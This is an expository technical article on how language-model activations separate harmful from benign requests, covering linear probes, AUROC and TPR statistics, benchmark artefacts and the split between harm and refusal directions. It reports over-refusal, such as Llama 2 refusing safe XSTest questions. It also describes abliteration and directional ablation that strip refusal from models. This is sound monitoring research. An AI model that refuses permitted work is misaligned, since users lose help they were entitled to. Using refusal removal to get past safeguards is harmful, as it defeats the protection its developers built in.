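# Measuring the shape of the boundary between harmful and benign requests inside language models

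## Activations, requests and the two boundaries between harmful and benign

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse requests for help with serious harm. While processing a request, a model computes long vectors of numbers called activations, and the activations for harmful requests tend to fall in a different region from those for benign requests. Researchers study the shape of the boundary between the two regions by measuring, among other things, how well a flat surface separates the two groups, how many dimensions the separation takes up, and whether the boundary moves when a developer retrains the model.

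Much of the interest is practical. To monitor what users ask for, a classifier that works on activations needs only a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per request (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). The same geometry is also relevant to over-refusal, where a model turns down a request it should have answered.

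### How a prompt becomes a vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each one. Every layer then makes two additions to the vector at each position. An attention step adds information from that position and the ones before it, and a small feed-forward network (MLP) adds the result of a further computation on that position alone. Leaving out some technical steps, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, write this as

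$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}),$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ on entry to layer $l$.

Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. An activation is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position for one input. The number of entries in it is the model's width, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model that many of these studies use, has a width of 4,096.

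A ten-token question sent through 32 layers produces 320 activations, but studies that compare requests usually use one vector per request. An extraction protocol reduces the activations to that vector by specifying which layer and token position to use, how to pool if there are several positions, and whether the prompt goes in as raw text or in the model's chat format, with a system prompt and markers for whose turn it is. Published protocols differ a good deal. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of the raw text. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the last token of a chat-formatted prompt with a one-line system prompt. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), work on steering commonly uses either the final prompt token or an average over the tokens of the reply. The last token is popular because each position can attend only to itself and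 earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole prompt. In chat format, though, that token is usually a marker after the user's words.

The harm direction found in a model depends on the protocol used to extract it. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared two protocols on the same chat-formatted prompts at the same layer. One used the activation at the last token, and the other took the largest value of each coordinate over the prompt's tokens. Across four instruction-tuned models, the two resulting harm directions were about 73° apart.

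### Directions, hyperplanes and what researchers do with them

A direction is a vector of length one. The dot product $w \cdot x$ of a direction $w$ with an activation $x$ is a single number, the activation's position along that direction. The simplest way to find a useful direction is to average the activations of the harmful prompts, average those of the benign prompts, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}.$$

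This is the difference-of-means direction (after rescaling to length one).

A hyperplane is the set of points $x$ where $w \cdot x + b = 0$ for some fixed vector $w$ and offset $b$. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat 4,095-dimensional surface in 4,096. It divides the space into two sides, with $w \cdot x + b$ positive on one and negative on the other.

Unlike in three dimensions, two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, which for $d = 4{,}096$ is 0.016, or about one degree away from perpendicular. Perpendicular directions for two concepts are therefore weak evidence that the model represents them separately. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how this observation weakened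 an earlier set of results about perpendicular concepts. An angle of 73° (cosine 0.29) is considerably more overlap than uniformly random directions would typically have.

Probing fits a small classifier, usually a linear one with score $w \cdot x + b$, to labelled activations and applies it to new activations. Probing doesn't change the model, so it can show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

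Steering adds a vector $v$ to the activations $h$ while the model runs, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) and most other work use $\alpha$ for the strength. If the model's behaviour shifts as $\alpha$ grows, the direction $v$ has some causal influence on that behaviour.

Erasure transforms activations so that a specified class of classifiers can no longer detect a concept in them. Llorente-Saguer uses a simple version as a test, subtracting each activation's component along a direction and then fitting a new probe to measure how much of the signal remains.

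### The label, the probe boundary and the refusal boundary

"Harmful" can describe a request, a classifier's output or the reason for a refusal, and these do not always match. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions written in alarming vocabulary and 200 unsafe counterparts made by small edits. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program, and its unsafe counterpart is about killing a person.

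The label is a human judgement about the text and doesn't depend on any model's internals. In XSTest, it records what a well-calibrated model should do, though Röttger and colleagues say only that models should refuse the unsafe questions "for most applications".

The probe boundary is the surface in activation space where a trained probe's prediction changes from benign to harmful. It depends on the extraction protocol, the training prompts and the type of classifier. A linear probe's boundary is flat by construction, regardless of the model's internal structure. If "kill" appeared only in the harmful training prompts, the probe may well misclassify the Python question as harmful.

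The refusal boundary is the surface where the model switches from answering to refusing. It depends on everything the later layers do with an activation, and because those layers are nonlinear, the architecture doesn't require it to be flat.

| Probe's reading | Model's behaviour | Python question (label: benign) | Contrast question (label: harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| benign | answers | all three agree | probe and model both miss the harm |
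| harmful | answers | false alarm by the probe | harm is readable, yet the model answers |
| benign | refuses | over-refusal that the probe does not share | refusal that the probe cannot explain |
| harmful | refuses | probe and model make the same mistake | all three agree |

Several of these disagreements appear in experiments. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained probes on 100 malicious and 100 ordinary prompts in each of three models, holding some back for testing. The probes separated those two groups well but classified harmless prompts of the kind that provoke over-refusal much as they classified malicious ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that activations at the last token of the instruction grouped by whether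 the instruction was harmful, even when the model refused a harmless instruction or accepted a harmful one. At the last token of the whole prompt, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Zhang and colleagues used the last token of the input, which may account for much of the difference between the two papers' results.

Locating the refusal boundary takes some care, because it moves with context and because refusals come in degrees. Röttger and colleagues sorted replies by hand into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6% when it ran with its original system prompt. Without that prompt the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. The weights and the questions were the same in both runs. (Newer models do much better on XSTest; Llama 3 70B answers nearly all of the safe questions.)

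Counting refusals automatically also introduces errors. Matching on opening phrases such as "I'm sorry" marks condolences for a dead hamster as a refusal. It also detected refusals on only 7.5% of the unsafe questions for an unmoderated Mistral model, where human annotators found full or partial refusals on 36%. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses a faster proxy, the probability that the reply will begin with a token typical of that model's refusals, such as "I" for Gemma 2B. This gives a continuous value for every prompt without generating any text, which helps find where behaviour switches, but the reply may not continue as its first token suggests.

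### The prompt sets

Six collections of prompts recur throughout this research.

| Set | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | direct instructions to do something harmful | 520 |
| HarmBench | harmful behaviours across a broad range of topics | 200 in the standard text set |
| JailbreakBench | harmful goals, each with a benign partner on the same topic | 100 harmful, 100 benign |
| Alpaca | ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips | studies draw samples of varying size |
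| XSTest | safe questions with alarming words, and unsafe contrasts | 250 safe, 200 unsafe |
| OR-Bench | benign requests that sound harmful, and a toxic set | 80,000 benign, of which 1,319 are "hard"; 655 toxic |

Studies often pair AdvBench with Alpaca, but the two sets are easy to separate because they differ in topic, phrasing and punctuation. Llorente-Saguer noticed that AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop while Alpaca prompts typically do not, so a classifier can separate them almost perfectly by checking only the punctuation. Stripping the final punctuation mark removes this difference. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that AdvBench is also repetitive, with several dozen entries that amount to the same request about bombs, and that it includes some requests no text model could carry out.

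*JailbreakBench* (2024) avoids duplicates and impossible tasks, and it matches harmful behaviours with benign ones, so topic is a much weaker clue to whether a request is harmful. But 18% of its harmful behaviours come from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. Testing a probe on JailbreakBench after training it on AdvBench therefore doesn't test it on entirely new material.

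Most of the hard benign prompts, which are harmless requests that use alarming words or touch a sensitive subject, come from XSTest and OR-Bench. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had one language model write toxic prompts and rewrite each into five milder versions, then labeled benign the versions that a majority of three other models judged safe. From these, they selected the hard subset by keeping the prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused.

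The labels in OR-Bench come from a vote, which can accept toxic prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the candidates were toxic before the vote, 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,400 prompts, more than the hard subset contains, so the estimate alone puts no useful limit on how much of that subset is mislabelled. Selecting the hard prompts for refusals probably raises their toxic share, since models refuse toxic prompts more often than safe ones. This matters for results such as Tsatsos's, where probes trained on XSTest flagged 29% to 42% of the hard prompts as unsafe. Most of those flags are presumably probe errors, but some of the flagged prompts may be mislabelled.

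### Why the shape matters

If a hyperplane separates harmful from benign activations, one vector $w$ and one offset $b$ describe the boundary. The sign of $w \cdot x + b$ classifies a request with activation $x$. The shortest shift to the boundary has length $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$ and lies along the same $w$ for every request. Removing the component along $w$ gives all activations the same score, so that probe can no longer separate them, though another probe may still find correlated information in other directions.

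None of this holds for a complicated boundary. Suppose the harmful activations filled a ball and the benign ones formed a shell around it. The difference of means would be zero and no hyperplane could separate the groups, even though distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. If the boundary curved more gently, a linear probe might work well on most prompts, but the shortest path across the boundary would point in different directions for different requests, so a steering vector fitted to some requests would not follow that path for others.

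The assumption that flat boundaries are workable comes from the linear representation hypothesis that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls this hypothesis the basis for steering vectors. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which all features are linear, from a weak form, in which some are. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral, which is evidence against the strong form. The weak form is very hard to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features they claim are linear.

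Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one location in it, one feature and one distribution of inputs. They also split the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that the feature is linearly *readable*, meaning that some linear function of the activation predicts it within a stated error. The second is that the model *uses* that representation, meaning that intervening on it produces the corresponding change in output.

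How a feature is defined can determine how well a linear probe detects it. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99% at one layer. Harmfulness could easily behave the same way, since "is harmful", "sounds harmful" and "gets refused" are different features that apply to many of the same requests.

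Which geometric properties are meaningful depends on when two representations count as the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ on this point. If any invertible linear change of coordinates leaves a representation the same, then separability by a hyperplane is meaningful, but angles and distances are not, because stretching the axes alters them. If only rotations leave it the same, all of these properties are meaningful. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. An arbitrary stretch is not generally guaranteed to do so when the model includes normalisation steps.

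For harmful requests, the hypothesis implies two testable claims, either of which could be true without the other. For a given model, layer and protocol, the first claim is that a hyperplane separates harmful from benign prompts of a stated kind with few errors. The second is that moving activations across that hyperplane changes whether the model refuses.

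## Measuring how well a flat boundary separates the two classes

To test whether a hyperplane separates harmful from benign prompts, a researcher runs labelled prompts through the model and stores one activation for each, using a fixed extraction protocol. The researcher fits a direction $w$ on one batch of activations and uses a second batch to choose the layer where the fit works best. The researcher then scores each remaining prompt from its activation $x$, as $s = w \cdot x$, and measures how far apart the harmful and benign scores are. Only this last batch is fair evidence, because the first two were used to choose the direction and the layer. Llorente-Saguer, for example, fitted directions on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chose layers with 50 more of each, and tested on 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts.

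### Fitting the direction

The difference of means, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ (plus for harmful, minus for benign), ignores how the activations scatter around their means. If both classes spread widely along some axis and the difference of means leans towards that axis, the scores overlap more than they need to. The Fisher discriminant corrects for this:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the components along which activations vary a lot. If the scatter is the same in every direction, the Fisher discriminant and the difference of means coincide. The difficulty is estimating $\Sigma$. With 200 activations its rank is at most 198, so in 4,096 dimensions it has no inverse, and researchers have to regularise it, for instance by adding a small constant to the diagonal.

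Logistic regression fits $w$ and the offset $b$ together by minimising

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right),$$

with $y_i = +1$ for harmful prompts and $-1$ for benign ones. Prompts close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it contribute most to the sum. It usually needs a penalty on the length of $w$, because the weights grow without limit if the training prompts are perfectly separable.

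A fourth method, soft-AUC, works on pairs. Llorente-Saguer maximised

$$\hat{U}(w) = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i \in +} \sum_{j \in -} \sigma\big(w \cdot (x_i - x_j)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A term is close to 1 if harmful prompt $i$ scores well above benign prompt $j$, and close to 0 if the order is reversed. The search starts from the difference of means and adjusts $w$ in small steps, keeping its length at one. It doesn't move far: across 12 models the final direction was on average 9° from the starting one.

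### Statistics for the scores

The discriminability index d' is the gap between the two mean scores in units of their pooled standard deviation:

$$d' = \frac{m_+ - m_-}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}.$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each class's scores. The signal-to-noise ratio, which *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adapts to activations, looks similar but doesn't project onto a direction first:

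$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}.$$

The trace of a covariance matrix is the sum of the variances of all coordinates, so the SNR counts scatter in every direction, including directions that don't affect the score. If the scatter were equal in all $D$ coordinates, the SNR would be $d'^2/(2D)$, with $d'$ measured along the difference of means. For $d' = 3$ and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.001. Real activations scatter much less evenly, but the example shows that a flat boundary can separate the classes very well even when the SNR is tiny.

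AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt outscores a random benign one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_+ = s_-).$$

TPR at 1% FPR fixes the threshold $\tau$ that 1% of benign requests score above, so $P(s_- > \tau) = 0.01$, and reports the fraction of harmful requests that score above it, $P(s_+ > \tau)$. This measures performance at a threshold that a developer might conceivably use, whereas AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag a third of all benign requests and that no developer would use.

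Two bell curves show how differently these numbers behave. Let benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores a normal distribution with mean d' and the same standard deviation. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one then has mean d' and variance 2, which gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2}), \qquad \mathrm{TPR\ at\ 1\%\ FPR} = \Phi(d' - 2.326),$$

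where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and 2.326 is the point that 1% of benign scores exceed.

| d' | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.37 |
| 2.75 | 0.974 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.95 |

A probe with d' = 3 catches about 86 more of every 1,000 harmful requests than one with d' = 2.75, but its AUROC is less than 0.01 higher, a difference most readers of a results table would treat as a tie. Around d' = 3, TPR rises about eleven times as fast as AUROC.

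Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, out of 100,000 requests the d' = 3 probe catches 75 of the 100 harmful ones and also flags 999 benign ones.

### Why training accuracy means nothing

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways a hyperplane can divide a set of points. Take $N$ points in $n$ dimensions in general position, which roughly means that they have no linear dependencies beyond those the dimension forces on them. There are $2^N$ ways to assign two labels to them. As *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states the theorem, the number of these labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can produce is exactly

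$$C(N, n) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

An offset gives the hyperplane one more free parameter, so the number of separable labellings becomes $C(N, n+1)$, as *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) explains. For the four corners of a square, this gives $C(4,3) = 2(1+3+3) = 14$ of the 16 labellings. In the other two, each class consists of two diagonally opposite corners.

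When $N$ is no larger than $n+1$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and the count is $2^N$, so hyperplanes can produce every labelling. A study with 200 prompts and 4,096-dimensional activations is well within this range. Some hyperplane will perfectly separate the harmful prompts from the benign ones, and others will separate the same prompts by alphabetical order or by coin toss. Separability is guaranteed only up to 4,097 prompts, but a random labelling still has a 50% chance of being separable at 8,194, twice the number of free parameters. In high dimensions, the chance drops from nearly one to nearly zero around that point, according to the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019). Nonlinear probes are typically even more flexible. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) explains that Cover's count also applies after a nonlinear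 map to another space, usually one with more dimensions.

Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model represents harm. The first remedy is to test the hyperplane on held-out prompts, since one that merely fits the training labels can't be expected to classify new prompts correctly.

The second remedy is control labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read grammatical categories from activations. Their control task gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could do well only by learning the arbitrary assignment. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*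 (2026), if selectivity is low, a researcher can't tell whether the probe's success comes from the property of interest.

Whole prompts rarely repeat the way words do, so the usual equivalent is to shuffle the labels of all the prompts and run the procedure again. Held-out AUROC should then be near 0.5. A clearly higher value suggests that some test prompts were also in the fitting batch, with the same shuffled labels.

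Scoring a direction on the prompts used to fit it also inflates d'. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) measured d' in 14 models, using the same 16 pairs of prompts to fit the difference of means, choose the layer and compute the separation. One Llama model had a d' of 8.37, but when Messenger resampled the pairs 1,000 times, the 95% interval ran from 3.64 to 7.95, entirely below that estimate. Across all models and concepts, the median interval was 3.4 standard deviations wide. Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval.

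### A near-ceiling result in twelve models

The most detailed measurements of harm detection with a single direction come from Llorente-Saguer. The main set was 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3). Each family included a base model without chat training, an instruction-tuned model, and an "abliterated" version of the instruction-tuned model, with the refusal direction removed from its weights. Because base models have no chat format, the main protocol used raw text and took the largest value of each coordinate over the prompt's tokens.

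With 100 examples per class, the soft-AUC direction reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 and a mean TPR at 1% FPR of 0.797. The difference of means reached 0.975 and 0.706. Two equal-variance Gaussians with those AUROCs would give TPRs of 0.74 and 0.67, so the bell-curve example is approximately right here, though it slightly underestimates the TPR. AUROC ranged only from 0.970 to 0.991 across models. In each family, the abliterated model's AUROC was within about 0.01 of the instruction-tuned model's.

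The TPR figures are much less certain than the AUROCs because only seven or eight benign prompts, 1% of the 750, set the threshold. For the abliterated Qwen2.5 model, the 95% interval was 0.975 to 0.986 for AUROC and 0.455 to 0.840 for TPR.

AUROC stayed between 0.98 and 0.99 in larger Qwen3.5 models, up to 9 billion parameters. Using more than about 50 examples per class did not improve the difference of means. Reading the last token of a chat-formatted prompt improved results on the four instruction-tuned models, with a mean AUROC of 0.993 and a TPR of 0.908.

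The results depended on the layer in one model family, Qwen2.5. Both projection methods fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20 of 24, while a method that scores the angle between an activation and a fitted direction stayed above 0.95. Harmful and benign prompts were therefore still distinguishable in those layers, but the projections did not capture the difference.

#### The punctuation artefact and transfer to other benchmarks

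Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from AdvBench and Alpaca. Without this step, a classifier that checks only for final punctuation would have had an AUROC above 0.99, higher than the 0.982 from activations. Held-out prompts from the same two datasets would not have exposed this artefact, because they follow the same punctuation patterns. Shuffling the labels would not have exposed it either, because that breaks every link between the labels and the prompts, including the one with punctuation. Testing on other datasets would have exposed it. The HarmBench and JailbreakBench prompts in this study had no final punctuation, so the classifier would have marked all of them benign.

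This makes transfer between datasets a stronger test. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on AdvBench and Alpaca alone and applied them to three other datasets. The AUROCs below are averages over the 12 models, using soft-AUC.

| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest (safe questions) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

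The losses are small, and the worst single model still scored 0.941. The second column is odd because all three harmful sets were easier to separate from XSTest than from ordinary Alpaca instructions, even though XSTest's alarming vocabulary was meant to make it the hard case. A likely reason is the difference in form between XSTest's short questions and AdvBench's instructions. Llorente-Saguer used JailbreakBench's harmful goals but not their benign counterparts, which would have been a harder comparison.

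Even random directions reached AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74, after Llorente-Saguer reversed the sign of any that scored below 0.5. Prompt length may partly explain this. The maximum over a longer prompt tends to be larger in every coordinate, so almost any direction carries some information about length.

#### Comparison with safety classifiers

Llorente-Saguer ran the same test on classifiers trained specifically to flag unsafe text. Llama Guard 3 (AUROC 0.994, TPR 0.932) and WildGuard (AUROC 0.998, TPR 0.996) did better than the activation probe. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.939 but a TPR of only 0.304, so it missed about 70% of the harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Gaussian scores with the same AUROC would give a TPR of 0.44. The shortfall comes largely from XSTest. With Alpaca as the benign set, ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts, depending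 on their source, but with XSTest, which was easy for the probe, it caught only 15% to 31%.

### Reports that the classes overlap

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*. They collected 32,507 prompts, including benign ones from Alpaca, harmful ones from AdvBench and five other datasets, and jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals). They ran these through one model, Vicuna-7B, and plotted the last-token activations. They reported that harmful and benign activations overlap in most layers and "are not linearly separable".

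Much of the disagreement is about method. Gao and colleagues based this observation on multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plot so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. Such a plot mainly shows the directions in which activations vary most, and the harm direction is usually not one of them. Llorente-Saguer found an angle of about 82° between the harm direction and the direction of greatest variation among benign prompts. Scoring prompts along the latter direction gave a mean AUROC of only 0.665. Two classes can therefore overlap heavily on a plot even when a hyperplane in the full space separates them well.

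The same objection applies to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which concludes that safe and unsafe prompts are inherently difficult to separate from activations alone. The paper used k-means, without labels, to split XSTest activations into two clusters, which matched the safe and unsafe labels with less than 76% accuracy at every layer. But k-means groups points by overall distance, so it tends to split them along the largest differences, which may be in topic or phrasing. A classifier trained with the labels could find a smaller difference that k-means missed.

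Gao and colleagues rightly point out that two classes can look linearly separable because the sample is small. When they redrew a plot from an earlier study with its original 100 prompts per type, the harmful and benign activations looked linearly separable, but with 5,000 per type they did not. Small samples contain few of the unusual prompts that fall on the wrong side of a boundary, and those prompts determine TPR at 1% FPR.

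The two papers also use "linearly separable" in different senses. In the strict sense, two classes are inseparable if every flat boundary misplaces at least one prompt, so a probe that misses 20% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate hasn't separated them. Llorente-Saguer uses the phrase to mean a high AUROC. Harmful and benign activations can easily have an AUROC of 0.98 without being separable in the strict sense.

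Results for base models also conflict. Messenger found d' values of only 0.69 and 0.48 in two Llama base models, against 4.55 to 8.37 in six of seven instruction-tuned models, and concluded that safety training creates the separation. Llorente-Saguer found AUROCs of at least 0.970 in all four base models tested. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports 0.907 to 0.944 for three base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for their safety-trained counterparts, and attributes the separation to pretraining. The difference may come from Messenger's prompts, which were pairs with nearly the same wording, such as a question about building an explosive device at home and one about building a birdhouse at home. Messenger read the activation at the last token, after the words that differ. With only 16 pairs, it is hard to be sure.

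### How the benign set changes the result

An AUROC compares two sets of prompts, and changing the benign set can alter it as much as changing the model. *TERM* (2026) measured how evenly ten models spread their attention over a prompt. Replacing school maths problems with harmless instructions as the benign set lowered the AUROC in many layers when AdvBench was the harmful set.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues found a much larger effect in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026). They converted an intermediate activation at each token of a prompt into a probability distribution over the next token and computed its entropy, which is high when the distribution is spread over many tokens. Each prompt's score was the share of token-to-token steps where the entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. The mean AUROC was 0.941 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B when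 the benign prompts were routine chat requests and other ordinary prompts. It dropped to 0.348 and 0.347, respectively, with JailbreakBench's benign prompts, which resemble its harmful ones in topic and style.

An AUROC below 0.5 means the benign prompts tended to score as *more* harmful than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful. The score is a trend in entropy, not a projection onto a direction, so the result doesn't show that a hyperplane would fail on the same prompts.

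Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested that directly with a close adaptation of Llorente-Saguer's method. For each of five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Schwarz fitted a difference of means on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 for separating held-out AdvBench prompts from XSTest prompts. The main test used 70 pairs of requests on the same topic and similar in form, one harmful and one legitimate. For example, one request might involve deploying malware and the other analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. On these pairs, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. If the scores were Gaussian, that would correspond to catching roughly 6% to 21% of harmful requests at 1% FPR.

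Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher 83% to 93% of the time. The trouble is that topic moves the scores too, so a harmless question about malware can outscore a harmful request about something milder, and no single threshold works for all topics. Thresholds that Schwarz set to catch about 95% of AdvBench prompts wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe questions but 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs. (Whether probes in general carry over to new kinds of requests is a larger question than these pairs can settle.)

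When one direction has a low AUROC, another hyperplane may still separate the classes well. Schwarz also trained classifiers on the matched pairs, keeping both members of a pair in the same cross-validation fold. In the three models tested, linear and nonlinear classifiers reached AUROCs between 0.980 and 0.995 on held-out pairs. The difference between AdvBench and Alpaca points in a different direction from the one that separates these pairs, presumably because those two sets differ in topic and style as well as in harm.

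Schwarz also trained classifiers on the text alone, using counts of words or short character sequences with extra weight for rare ones. Fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca, they reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on AdvBench against XSTest, so vocabulary alone can produce most of the near-perfect separation on those benchmarks. On the matched pairs, the same classifiers dropped to 0.535 and 0.567, close to guessing, while the activation probes still scored at least 0.701. This is reasonable evidence that the activations contain information about harm beyond word choice.

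Training on the matched pairs removed that advantage. The word-count classifier then reached 0.955 on held-out pairs, and classifiers using the activations did not do measurably better than the text-only ones. Perhaps the harmless requests share words associated with legitimate work, such as "analyse" or "authorised", which a classifier can learn from a few dozen examples.

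## Recognising harm and refusing are different directions

In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues identified a direction that controls refusal. They ran equal numbers of harmful and harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. They then subtracted the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones to get the direction. Removing the component along this direction stopped the model from refusing most harmful instructions, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. The result held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

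These tests showed that the direction has a causal effect on behaviour, but not what it represents. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones, so the two groups of prompts differ both in harmfulness and in what the model is about to do. As a simplification, suppose an activation is

$$x = x_0 + hH + rR + \text{noise},$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, $r$ is 1 if the model is about to refuse and 0 otherwise, and $H$ and $R$ are the corresponding shifts. If $h = r$ for every prompt, the difference of means is $H + R$, and more prompts of the same kind won't help to separate the two parts. That takes prompts where $h$ and $r$ differ, which are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

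*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested benign prompts that models refuse. Its reference direction was fitted to refused harmful and answered benign prompts. Other directions fitted to the same contrast had a mean cosine of 0.96 with the reference, even with very small samples, but the mean was only about 0.10 for directions fitted to refused benign and answered benign prompts. In the simplified model, this second contrast gives $R$ alone, so either $R$ is a small part of the usual direction or models refuse benign requests along a different direction. The paper favours the second explanation, but it also found the benign-refusal directions less stable. Noise by itself lowers a cosine, so it may account for part of the low value.

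### Two token positions

Zhao and colleagues noted that refusal depends heavily on the chat-format markers after the user's words, so they compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. The full request is available at both tokens, so any difference between the activations reflects processing that happens in between.

At each position, Zhao and colleagues computed the centre of the refused harmful prompts and the centre of the accepted harmless ones, then checked which centre the mismatched prompts were closer to. The mismatched prompts grouped by harm at the first position and by refusal at the second. When they also tested neighbouring tokens, the last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mismatched prompt were closer to the centre that matched their harmfulness in all three models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2).

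Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the grouping at the last prompt token. If the model mistook the harmful requests it answered for harmless ones, they would be grouped with the harmless requests even if that position encoded only harm. Deciding between the two explanations requires an intervention.

#### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues extracted a harm direction with the same difference-of-means formula as the refusal direction, but at the last instruction token. *HARC* (2026) uses the same two definitions. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only around 0.1, though this is still about six times the typical value for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar cosine of 0.16 for GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The paper's harm direction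 came from matched harmful and harmless requests and had a d' of 5.01.

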